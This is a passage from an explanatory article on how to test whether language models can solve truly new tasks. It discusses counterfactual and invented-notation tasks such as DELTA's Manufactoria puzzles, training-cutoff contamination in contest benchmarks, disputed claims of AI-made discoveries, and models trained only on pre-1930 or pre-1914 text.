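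Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a much larger effect when they added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63%. Apple did not release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with newly generated remarks. A second model classified only 117 of the 945 remarks as irrelevant. One rejected remark was that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which a sensible reader might well use to solve the problem.

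With all the remarks included, the original drop reappeared. With only the irrelevant ones, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most two points, too little to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so newer models can't explain the difference. The filter may have favoured remarks that are easy to ignore, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect. Still, most of the drop in this repetition came from unclear questions.

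### Changed rules and invented words

Addition in base 8 is a familiar task with one rule changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues called such variants counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) and built them for eleven kinds of problem. Models of the time solved some of the variants, but did consistently worse on them than on the standard versions.

Letter puzzles show the same thing on a smaller scale. An experimenter can state that the alphabet runs in a shuffled order, which keeps the letters familiar but changes which letter follows which. Stevenson and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which GPT-3 did worse with a shuffled alphabet.

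When a task changes a rule rather than just the numbers, the old rule still gives an answer, which can make errors hard to interpret. A model that answers 83 to "57 + 26 in base 8" may be unable to carry at eight, or it may have carried at ten out of habit.

Invented words address a different kind of leak. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on sentences in which "hedgehog" is always the subject, then tests whether it can handle "hedgehog" as an object. The second use is held out from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data contains many examples of it. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, replaced such words with new strings of characters. The pretrained model they tested, T5, then generalised less well, and they concluded that earlier studies had overestimated its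 ability to generalise.

New words are easy to make, and a random string is safer than a pronounceable one that psychologists may already have used. But new words only prevent the model from using what it learned about the original words. The plonk puzzle in the table is a textbook syllogism, and the web has many of those. An odd string may also be harder to process, since the model splits it into several unfamiliar tokens.

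### Manufactoria

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on OMEGA, built DELTA, a set of programming problems designed so that the rules themselves would be new. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, they wanted problems that a model could not solve in many attempts, to test whether reinforcement learning would teach it to solve them.

The most unusual part of DELTA comes from Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010. Robots enter a factory carrying a tape of coloured symbols, and the player has to route them to the right exit using two kinds of machine. A puller removes the symbol at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that symbol's colour. A painter adds a symbol to the end. In the original, players lay these machines out on a grid. Sun and colleagues replaced the grid with a text language and put its manual in the prompt.

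The following program accepts any tape of red and blue symbols that contains a blue directly followed by a red:

```
START start:
    NEXT s0

PULLER_RB s0:
    [R] s0
    [B] s1

PULLER_RB s1:
    [B] s1
    [R] end

END end
```

With the tape RBBR, machine s0 removes the first red and the robot stays at s0. The next symbol is blue, so the robot moves to s1. It stays there after the second blue, and the final red sends it to the end, where the factory accepts it. If the tape runs out before the robot reaches the end, the factory rejects the robot because the program has no route for an empty tape.

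DELTA has 14 families of these puzzles. In the HAS family, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given run of colours, such as GGRBB. In PREPEND, it must put given colours at the front of the tape. In harder families, blue stands for 1 and red for 0, and the factory must do arithmetic on the resulting binary number. Of the models tested in 2025, only GPT-5 had any real success on the medium families, and none solved the hard ones.

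### From no successes to nearly all

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 742 HAS puzzles and tested it on 100 others. Before training, its pass@128 was 0%. If that figure covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, and its average success rate per attempt was probably below 0.03%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces the better ones, so when every attempt scores zero it has nothing to reinforce. The researchers therefore began with a warm-up phase, in which a program earned partial credit for each test tape it handled correctly. This soon stopped helping, with complete solutions still under 1% of attempts. But those few successes gave the method something to reinforce, so the researchers switched to rewarding only complete solutions.

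The success rate changed little for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly and ended near 100% on the unseen test puzzles. The researchers call this grokking, a term for sudden generalization after a long period without visible progress. They saw the same pattern when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model from another family on HAS.

No program passed all its tests on PREPEND, though partial credit rose a little before levelling off. This family is probably harder than HAS because HAS only requires reading the tape, while PREPEND requires putting colours at the front and a painter can write only at the end. One solution for a red and blue tape is to paint a yellow marker, then the new colours, and then move symbols from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warm-up does not work in every case.

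The HAS result is near transfer. The paper's example patterns for this family have three to five symbols in four colours. If all the patterns are that short, only 1,344 are possible, and the training set contains more than half of them. The trained model can't have succeeded on the test by memorising programs, because each pattern needs a different one, but it was applying one method to slightly different strings.

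### Whether Manufactoria was new

Sun and colleagues give three reasons for calling these puzzles out of distribution. First, solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites, and the text language cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Second, the puzzles are new rather than taken from the game. Third, they allow only two kinds of machine, so solving them takes strategies quite unlike those of ordinary programming.

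The notation was almost certainly new to any model trained before the researchers published their language. The individual puzzles were also new, although that is the easiest kind of novelty to achieve. The claim about strategies looks weak, at least for HAS. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, and building one that detects a given string is a standard exercise in computer science courses. The paper itself compares the game's logic to finite automata, which have been explained on the web for decades, and players have discussed Manufactoria in words as well as pictures.

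The paper's appendix contains better evidence than either argument. It includes one of the untrained model's failed attempts at the task of accepting tapes that contain BRRR. The model writes that it will simulate a finite state machine, then draws up a table of states that track how much of the pattern it has matched. So it had the general strategy before any reinforcement learning.

The attempt fails partly because none of its machines has the keyword PULLER_RB, so the program doesn't follow the manual. Its logic is also wrong. Any unexpected colour leads straight to rejection, so the factory could only accept tapes that begin with BRRR. A correct program has to fall back to an earlier state and carry on, as s0 and s1 do in the example above. The trained model's program gets both the syntax and the logic right.

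One printed attempt can't show how common each mistake was. Missing keywords can't have made every program fail completely, because the warm-up needed some programs to earn partial credit. But the attempt does narrow the claim. HAS is far from pretraining in notation but close to it in method. PREPEND and the arithmetic families are more likely to require a new method, though computer scientists have also studied machines that read from one end of a tape and write to the other.

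### The bouncing-ball problems

DELTA tests transfer with a second set of problems, BouncingSim. The model has to write a program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The polygon may rotate or move, and problems may include gravity, several balls or several containers. The task isn't new, and the researchers don't call it new. Programmers had already made a ball in a rotating shape a popular informal test of chatbots.

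They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 problems at the basic level, 1,000 from each of six families, and then tested it along OMEGA's three axes.

| Test | What changes | Complete solutions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Basic level | Nothing but the instance | 70–85% |
| Exploratory, easy | Slightly tighter containers and faster balls | 50–75% |
| Exploratory, medium | More of the same | 15–50% |
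| Exploratory, hard | More again | Under 10% |
| Compositional | Two practised features together, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| Transformative | Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near zero |

The model solved almost none of the compositional problems before training and 60–70% afterward, whereas the compositional gains in OMEGA were small. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine, because a program can include one module for the moving box and another for gravity. A mathematics problem that combines two skills often needs a new idea to connect them.

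The transformative result is harder to interpret. A correct general simulator should handle the special starting conditions that produce repeating motion like any others, although the researchers treat repeating motion as a case that demands a different kind of solution. In their construction, the ball also moves back and forth between two rotating polygons, one inside the other, and the test checks its timing over several cycles. Small numerical errors or the unfamiliar second wall could account for some of the failures.

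### Newer tasks that are also harder

A common complaint about all these methods is that they raise difficulty along with novelty, which makes it hard to attribute a lower score to either. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic problems are a clear example. Difficulty alone can lower scores substantially. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved their generators from easy to hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini lost 34 percentage points on graph problems and 72 on code, although the puzzle types stayed the same.

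Versions of a single template can also differ a lot in difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues searched each template for the fillings that were hardest for a model, judging difficulty by how much its written reasoning differed from its own correct solutions. These fillings caused drops in performance up to five times as large as those from random fillings. One filling of the shrimp problem is about as new as another, so novelty can hardly explain the difference.

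The complaint is justified, but experimenters can address it. One way is to use people as a control. Stevenson and colleagues did this, and their adults and children found the invented alphabet no harder than the Latin one. For arithmetic, experimenters can let a computer do the calculation. When Długosz and colleagues asked their models to write a short Python program and then ran it to get the answer, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect.

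Elicitation studies have a further advantage here because they can test the same items before and after the assistance, so the gain can't come from a change in difficulty. But a task like PREPEND is so hard that a real improvement may leave the score at zero.

### Testing the reading of a manual

An invented system also comes with instructions, and a model may fail because it misread them. The missing keyword in the Manufactoria attempt is one such mistake. If most of the 12,800 failures were like that, the training would mostly have taught the model to follow instructions more carefully.

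A comprehension check can help distinguish a model that doesn't understand a changed rule from one that understands it but can't reason with it. Wu and colleagues asked their models simple questions about each changed rule, and Stevenson and colleagues asked theirs which symbol came before or after another in the invented alphabet. Claude 3.5 passed that second check, but Llama 3.1 did badly on it, so the puzzles may have tested little more than Llama's ability to follow an unfamiliar list.

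DELTA has no such check, but one of its other experiments serves a similar purpose. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on 350 of the simplest Manufactoria puzzles. They then trained one copy on 560 pattern-matching puzzles (REGEX) and another on 535 puzzles about comparing binary numbers (COMPR), a family of similar difficulty. Finally, they trained both copies on HAS. The REGEX copy learned to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles, while the COMPR copy's score stayed low.

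Both copies had practised writing the notation on about 900 puzzles, so fluency in it can't explain the difference. HAS must require something else that the pattern puzzles taught or brought out. An elicitation study could control for fluency from the start by giving every model the same practice with the notation, and by separately counting programs that don't run and programs that run but give wrong results.

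The ability to read a specification and act on it is also useful in itself, and an invented system tests it well. But it is a mistake to report the result as success or failure at something else.

An invented system also stops being new once its inventors publish it. Sun and colleagues released their code in 2025, including the manual and puzzle families. A model whose training data extends past that release may already have trained on the text version of Manufactoria.

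## Tasks made after the training cutoff

A model finished before Sun and colleagues released their text version of Manufactoria cannot have trained on it. The same goes for any text written after a model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer says nothing entered the training data. Experimenters like this argument because it requires neither a puzzle generator nor access to the training data. They can, for example, give last week's contest problems to a model released last month.

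The argument holds only under three conditions, each of which can fail: the training data really ends at the cutoff, nobody published an equivalent task earlier, and the model can't look up the answer during the test.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers often give one cutoff date for a whole model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, compared such stated dates with what they call the effective cutoff: the date of the version of a source, such as Wikipedia, that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

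exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well. The researchers averaged it over the articles for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

For Pythia, a family of open models, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the RedPajama models had the lowest perplexity on article versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in that training data were versions from before 2023. Web crawls from 2023 still contain copies of articles from as far back as 2016, and the filters for removing duplicates missed many near-identical copies.

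A held-out test depends on the date of the newest text in the training data, however little of it there is. The effective cutoff matters to someone who asks a model about current tax law, but it is the wrong date to use for held-out tests. RedPajama's training data ran to early 2023, so an experimenter who took mid-2019 as its cutoff might test it on a problem from 2021 that the data could already contain.

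The main danger in relying on a stated cutoff is that the model may have trained on newer text, which could include the task. The stated date may cover only pretraining, while the examples used in post-training can be months newer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) recommends caution with declared dates, but notes that the release date is a hard upper bound for open-weight models. Later training can't change the weights that users have already downloaded. The bound is less reliable for models that run only on a company's servers, since the company may update them after release.

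### Old problems in new exams

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students, with 15 problems per paper. Students took the first 2025 paper in February, and the website MathArena had posted several language models' scores by the next day. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones scored 25% to 50%.

One observer had expected the models to score close to zero on the exam. He asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, to look for similar problems, and reported that an identical copy of the first problem was on the question-and-answer site Quora. He concluded that near-copies of the exam were available online.

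The problem is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is above 9, b + 7 is at least 17, so it must be 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and the answer is 70. An older exercise on finding when b + 7 divides 9b + 7 would be a semantic duplicate even if it didn't mention number bases.

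The report shows little more than that a problem can be older than its exam. Contest setters reuse standard ideas, so easy problems probably have close matches online every year. The observer stopped searching early because he thought the matches could not be a coincidence, but he would have had to run the same search on earlier exams to show that this one was unusual. Finding a problem on Quora also doesn't show that a given model trained on that page. One problem is worth 6.7 percentage points on a 15-problem exam, so a single match can't explain a score of 25% to 50%.

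Another early comparison found that the best models did about as well on the new exam as on the 2024 exam, whose solutions had been online for a year. This suggested that memorised solutions had not inflated the 2024 scores much. But 15 problems is a very small sample, and the two exams may have differed in difficulty. *MathArena* (2025), the paper behind the website, reports tests of over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. With this larger dataset, it confirms that contamination had affected older benchmarks, including AIME 2024.

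### Dated benchmarks and how they expire

MathArena's developers wait for new competitions, then use a program to extract the problems, sample solutions from each model and check the final answers. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) describes a similar system for programming. Its developers keep collecting problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and label each with its release date. An experimenter can then limit a model's test to problems released after the model's training cutoff.

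The dates also let an experimenter compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff, as Li and Flanigan did with whole datasets. Suppose a model scores 60% on the older problems and 45% on the newer ones. The newer problems may be harder, so the experimenter needs a reference model whose training ended before either set appeared. If the reference model scores 40% and 35%, difficulty accounts for about 5 of the 15 points, and the other 10 may come from contamination. This estimate assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same amount, which is only roughly true.

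A set of tasks chosen by release date stops being held out when newer models have later training cutoffs. In September 2026, *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, still used version 6 of LiveCodeBench, whose 1,055 problems date from May 2023 to April 2025. The paper mentions the release dates as a protection against contamination, but a model with a cutoff after April 2025 could have trained on any of these problems.

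Long before that, the usable part of the set becomes too small to give a precise score. Version 6 has about 44 problems for each month. For a model with a cutoff at the end of January 2025, only the last three months are usable, or about 130 problems. If the model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the full set.

Contest solutions usually go online soon after the contest, so a MathArena score is least likely to reflect training on the solutions if the model was released by the day of the contest. If a model released a year later scores higher on the same problems, it may be better at mathematics or may have trained on the solutions.

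A task can lose its held-out status only for models trained after it was written. Problems written in 2026 will always be new to weights released in 2025. An elicitation study can therefore keep using an older open-weight model, as long as its goal is to learn about that model.

### Looking up the answer

Deep Research found the Quora page because the observer asked for similar problems. If he had asked it to solve the problem, it might have found the same page and copied the answer. A training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because an agent with web access can read text published after the cutoff.

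Experimenters can cut off web access, but then they learn less about agents that will have it in normal use. They can also read the logs of the agent's searches and discard any attempt in which the agent opened a page with the solution.

Another option is to pick tasks that have no answer online. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which Claude designed proteins that bind to given targets. The company included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude couldn't draw on earlier successes from its training data or the web. It also made Claude check that its designs were original, but a separate check would be more convincing because Claude's own check depends on how well it searches.

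### Open research problems

Open research problems are the strongest case for using dates to define held-out tasks, because a problem that is really open has no solution to train on or look up.

First Proof, a mathematics challenge from early 2026, came close to this. Its ten research problems had been solved, but The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the authors had never published the solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the authors solved them. One advantage of using problems with unpublished solutions is that graders already know a correct answer.

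People can still help a model when the answer is held out. According to The Stack, OpenAI's first attempts at First Proof included human prompting that broke the rules. A mathematician's prompt can contain half the method, so an elicitation study has to count such prompts as assistance.

Human hints are a much smaller worry in OpenAI's October 2026 release. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 372 results, about 9% of the problems tried, solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt.

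But a problem may be listed as open only because the list's maintainers don't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them open because he didn't know of those papers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions the criticism OpenAI received for overstating GPT-5's role. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is literature search, and these problems were never held out as the announcement implied.

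A few problems wrongly labeled "open" can matter a lot, because a model is likely to solve problems with forgotten solutions more often than truly open ones. Suppose 2% of 4,000 "open" problems already had solutions in the literature. If a model solved all 80, they would make up more than a fifth of 372 results. The 2% is only an illustration, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's list was that inaccurate.

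Famous open problems are much safer as held-out tasks, since specialists would probably have noticed a solution. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* selected results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. A decade without progress is more reassuring if people were working on the problem during that time than if they had lost interest.

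### Answer, method and subject

Even when a problem is unsolved, the model may have trained on most of what its solution requires. An experimenter can hold out the answer, the method or the whole subject, and evidence that one of these was held out is not evidence that the others were.

OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on the day of its October release. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for doing so probably doesn't exist. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and nobody had proved or refuted it.

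The answer, in this case the proof, was therefore held out from all training data, but the subject was not, because researchers had been publishing partial results, failed approaches and introductions for students for more than twenty years. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years, so she was well placed to know what others had tried. Her remark is good evidence that the central idea was new, but it doesn't show how many of the smaller steps were standard, since a new construction can consist of familiar parts.

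The proof did not appear in the literature before October 2026, which shows that the answer was new, but only someone who knows the literature can tell whether the method was also new.

A disproof that OpenAI published in May 2026 gives even better evidence about the answer, because a model that repeated what it had read would have given the wrong one. The unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Since Erdős's original work, mathematicians had mostly believed that arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best possible. According to OpenAI, an internal model found an infinite family of arrangements that beats them by a polynomial factor, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

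### The disputed enzyme system

Unpublished findings are a harder case, because outsiders can't tell when somebody first knew them or who has passed them on.

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that its model had found the system with only high-level direction from scientists. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In the DNA of certain large viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for this enzyme sits near a long row of repeats, each about 200 letters long. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that agents running Claude surveyed such enzymes across 1.9 billion protein clusters. According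 to the session logs, Claude noticed the repeats while reading the DNA sequence directly.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had published nothing. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what his team had told Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

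Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre later said he could not show that Anthropic had used his work and was not accusing it of deliberately taking it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

The finding was held out if judged by publication date alone, but people had known it for at least a year. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the finding did not enter the training data by the most worrying route, but it could have entered by others. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and another bioengineer, Seth Shipman, told the New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Things that many specialists know tend to get into talks, theses and conference abstracts, some of which end up on the web.

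The session logs are decent evidence that Claude found the repeats in the data. A repeated stretch of two hundred letters is conspicuous to anyone who reads the sequence, and Yoon and colleagues trace the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Independent rediscovery therefore looks more likely than a leak. But the logs can't rule out a leak, because a model trained on text about the repeats would also have found them, perhaps sooner.

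Anthropic could investigate further by searching its training data, which outsiders can't do. It could look for "jumbotrons", the nickname Mestre's team gave the enzymes, near any mention of reverse transcriptases. A match would show that the data included some of the team's work. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the work was absent, since a description of the repeats might not include the nickname.

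Anyone who writes held-out tasks risks leaking them into training data before publication. For example, a researcher who asks a chatbot to proofread an unpublished benchmark sends the tasks to a company that may train on them, depending on the terms of the account.

### What a date establishes

A date can be close to conclusive evidence that a single item is held out. If the developer released the weights before anyone wrote the item, and the model had no web access during the test, the model can't have had access to that wording. It may still have trained on an older semantic duplicate, so it is worth searching the web for close matches and dropping any item that has one.

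A new item can still belong to an old task family, as the dataset on entailment in legal wills did. The AIME also has new problems every year on much the same mathematics. A family is new only if it appeared after the model did, as with exercises in a programming language released later.

A problem written after the training cutoff may still need a method from the nineteenth century. An experimenter who wants to claim that a method was new should find out when it was first described, by searching the literature or asking a specialist.

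In an elicitation study, the date of any assistance given to the model matters too. Suppose an experimenter takes a model released in January, fine-tunes it on problems downloaded in April, and then tests it on a contest from March. The contest is held out from pretraining, but its problems and solutions may well be in the April download. Using fine-tuning data collected before the contest avoids the most direct leak.

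If a model finished training last month, few methods are both new to it and simple enough for a test. Such methods are much easier to find for a model trained only on text from before 1930, since almost all of computer programming would be new to it.

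## Models whose pretraining data is known or restricted

An experimenter who controls a model's training data can test it on a task that is new to that model, even if other models have trained on it. Even long division would work, if the model had never trained on any. The experimenter can search an open corpus to check that the task is missing, filter the task out and retrain, train only on text from before the task existed, or generate all of the training data. In general, the more of the data the experimenter controls, the less the model resembles the ones that people use.

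### Searching an open corpus

One match shows that a task is in a corpus, but showing that it is absent requires searching everything the model trained on, including mid-training and post-training data, and recognising the task in any form.

Searching a corpus for a string can show that a task is absent only if the task can't exist without that string. The Manufactoria programs in DELTA need keywords such as PULLER_RB for their machines, so a corpus with none of those keywords contains no working program in that language. Addition in base 8 has no such required string, because a textbook might call it octal arithmetic and a children's book might describe how people with eight fingers would count.

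Searching by meaning catches more of these variants, but the search of Olmo 3's pretraining data covered only 1% of it. A sample can still give an upper limit on how common a task is. Suppose a check of 10,000 random documents finds no base-8 arithmetic. If a share p of all documents contains some, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The true share is therefore probably below 0.03%, but in a corpus of a billion documents, up to 300,000 could still contain base-8 arithmetic.

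Whether 300,000 documents would make a difference depends on how much exposure a model needs, and only a training experiment can show that.

### Filtering a phenomenon out

If the pretraining data contains the task, the experimenter can delete it and train a new model on the rest. Linguists have used this method to study grammar. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed sentences containing phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun. Models trained without these sentences still learned the construction better than scrambled versions of it, apparently by generalising from more common phrases such as "a few days". Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training*, removed a wide range of constructions and found that two kinds of neural network still did surprisingly well on them. In both studies,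 the pretraining data still contained constructions closely related to the ones removed.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tried to remove arithmetic from an open recreation of GPT-2's training corpus. They spelled out numbers below a million as words and dropped every document that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", which left about 45% of the documents. They then trained one model of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on the filtered text and another on an unfiltered sample of equal size.

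Both models were then trained on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared in these only as the last digit of an answer such as 10. The test used sums like 2 + 6 + 0, and neither model learned to solve them in 50,000 training steps. When the training data included 64 sums with zero, the filtered model got over 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. A model of the same size with no language pretraining needed about twice as many such sums to match it.

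The filter had gaps. It kept dates and times in common formats, and the text still contained words like "zero" and "nothing".

A bigger problem is that the unfiltered model also failed, even though its training data included plenty of arithmetic. So did two open billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Pythia. For these, Zeng and colleagues replaced every digit and sign with a new token, so the models could not rely on symbols they had already learned. Llama 3.2 could almost certainly have solved 6 + 0 in ordinary notation. Its failure suggests that the experiment tests whether a model can work out what an unfamiliar symbol means, not whether it has the concept of zero. Nine was also among the hardest held-out digits, which fits this explanation.

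The halved number of examples is the more useful result. The two models had the same architecture and the same practice, so the difference measures how much language pretraining helped with learning the new sums.

### Training only on old text

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried to exclude everything written after 1930 from the training data of their model, talkie. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The researchers chose 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. The cutoff also excludes writing about digital computers. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation.

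On average, the twin did better on standard benchmarks. Leaving out questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text could learn to program from examples, using the Python problems in HumanEval. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. They compared pairs of old-text and modern models of increasing size. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, but improved slowly as they grew. All of their correct programs were either one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

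In the best of these, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus. The researchers take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. That seems generous, because the test allowed 100 attempts and the encoder has only a few signs and numbers to change, so a model that copied it with occasional errors might make the right change by luck. Comparing how often the model made this change with how often it made equally small wrong ones would help show whether it was luck. Letter-shift ciphers are also far older than 1930, so the model had probably seen the idea in training, even though the notation was new to it.

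The modern twin controls for size, but it differs from talkie in the quality of its text as well as its exposure to programming. Talkie's training texts were transcribed from scans by software that makes mistakes. In the researchers' controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some of talkie's weakness at Python may therefore come from noisy text. A web corpus with all the programming filtered out would make a better comparison.

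### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues' own post shows that their model, talkie, is contaminated, although they call such models contamination-free by construction. When asked about the American president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. (A caption attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, but the main text attributes it to an earlier 7-billion-parameter model.) The larger model could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

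This is temporal leakage, the presence of text from after the intended cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions against it. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. Later text can get into such a model in several ways:

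| Route | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | A 1920 volume of a series that the catalogue dates to 1882 | Dating each volume separately, which neither team describes doing |
| Modern additions to an old work | An editor's introduction or footnotes | talkie: a classifier that flags documents with anachronistic runs of words |
| Digitisation | Library stamps, web addresses, or modern facts invented by transcription software | TypewriterLM: rules that delete stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses |
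| Post-training | Sample conversations written by a modern chatbot | TypewriterLM: answers built from the words of an old text |

Modern data is hardest to keep out during post-training, because no sample chatbot conversations exist from 1913. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one Claude model to judge its responses and another to hold conversations with it for further training. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles.

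Luo and colleagues instead accepted an answer only if each of its words came from a given passage published before 1914 or from a short list of function words such as "the". They controlled the questions less strictly. Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote the questions for nearly 288,000 more.

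### Testing for leaks

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how surprising each description was to a model, in bits per byte:

surprise = −Σ ln pᵢ / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of the description. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the figures comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. For the base version of TypewriterLM, the average rose from 1.24 for events before the cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. For the base version of talkie, it rose from 1.14 before its own cutoff to 1.61 after.

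An average like this can't detect a handful of leaks, so the researchers also tested the models on 1,744 of the events. A strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, and a relaxed standard required only the detail. The table gives the percentage of events that each instruction-tuned model recalled.

| Model | Before the cutoff: strict, relaxed | After the cutoff: strict, relaxed |
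|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 6.2, 20.3 | 0.1, 0.6 |
| talkie | 34.5, 53.3 | 0.0, 0.9 |

TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the events from before its cutoff, even by the relaxed standard, so the small leakage figures may understate how many later events leaked. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, about 3% of the later events would have leaked (0.6 / 20.3). The same calculation for talkie gives 1.7%. Lucky guesses would make these estimates too high. The estimates could also be too low, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than events from before the cutoff, which would make them harder to recall.

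Luo and colleagues then searched their corpus for the sources of three leaked facts. They found a likely source for the 1918 founding of Czechoslovakia in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model had described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which goes back to 1789. The catalogue gave each series the date of its first volume, so later volumes passed the date filter.

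They have not found a source for the third fact, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. So a search can miss text that is probably there, even when the whole corpus is available and the fact is specific. Transcription errors may be part of the reason. In a sample that Levine and colleagues print from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Because" appears as "J)ecause", which a search for the correct word would miss.

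Outsiders could not run even this kind of search on talkie when it came out, because its training data had not been released. Willison (2026) noted that the weights were freely available and hoped the developers would release the training data too.

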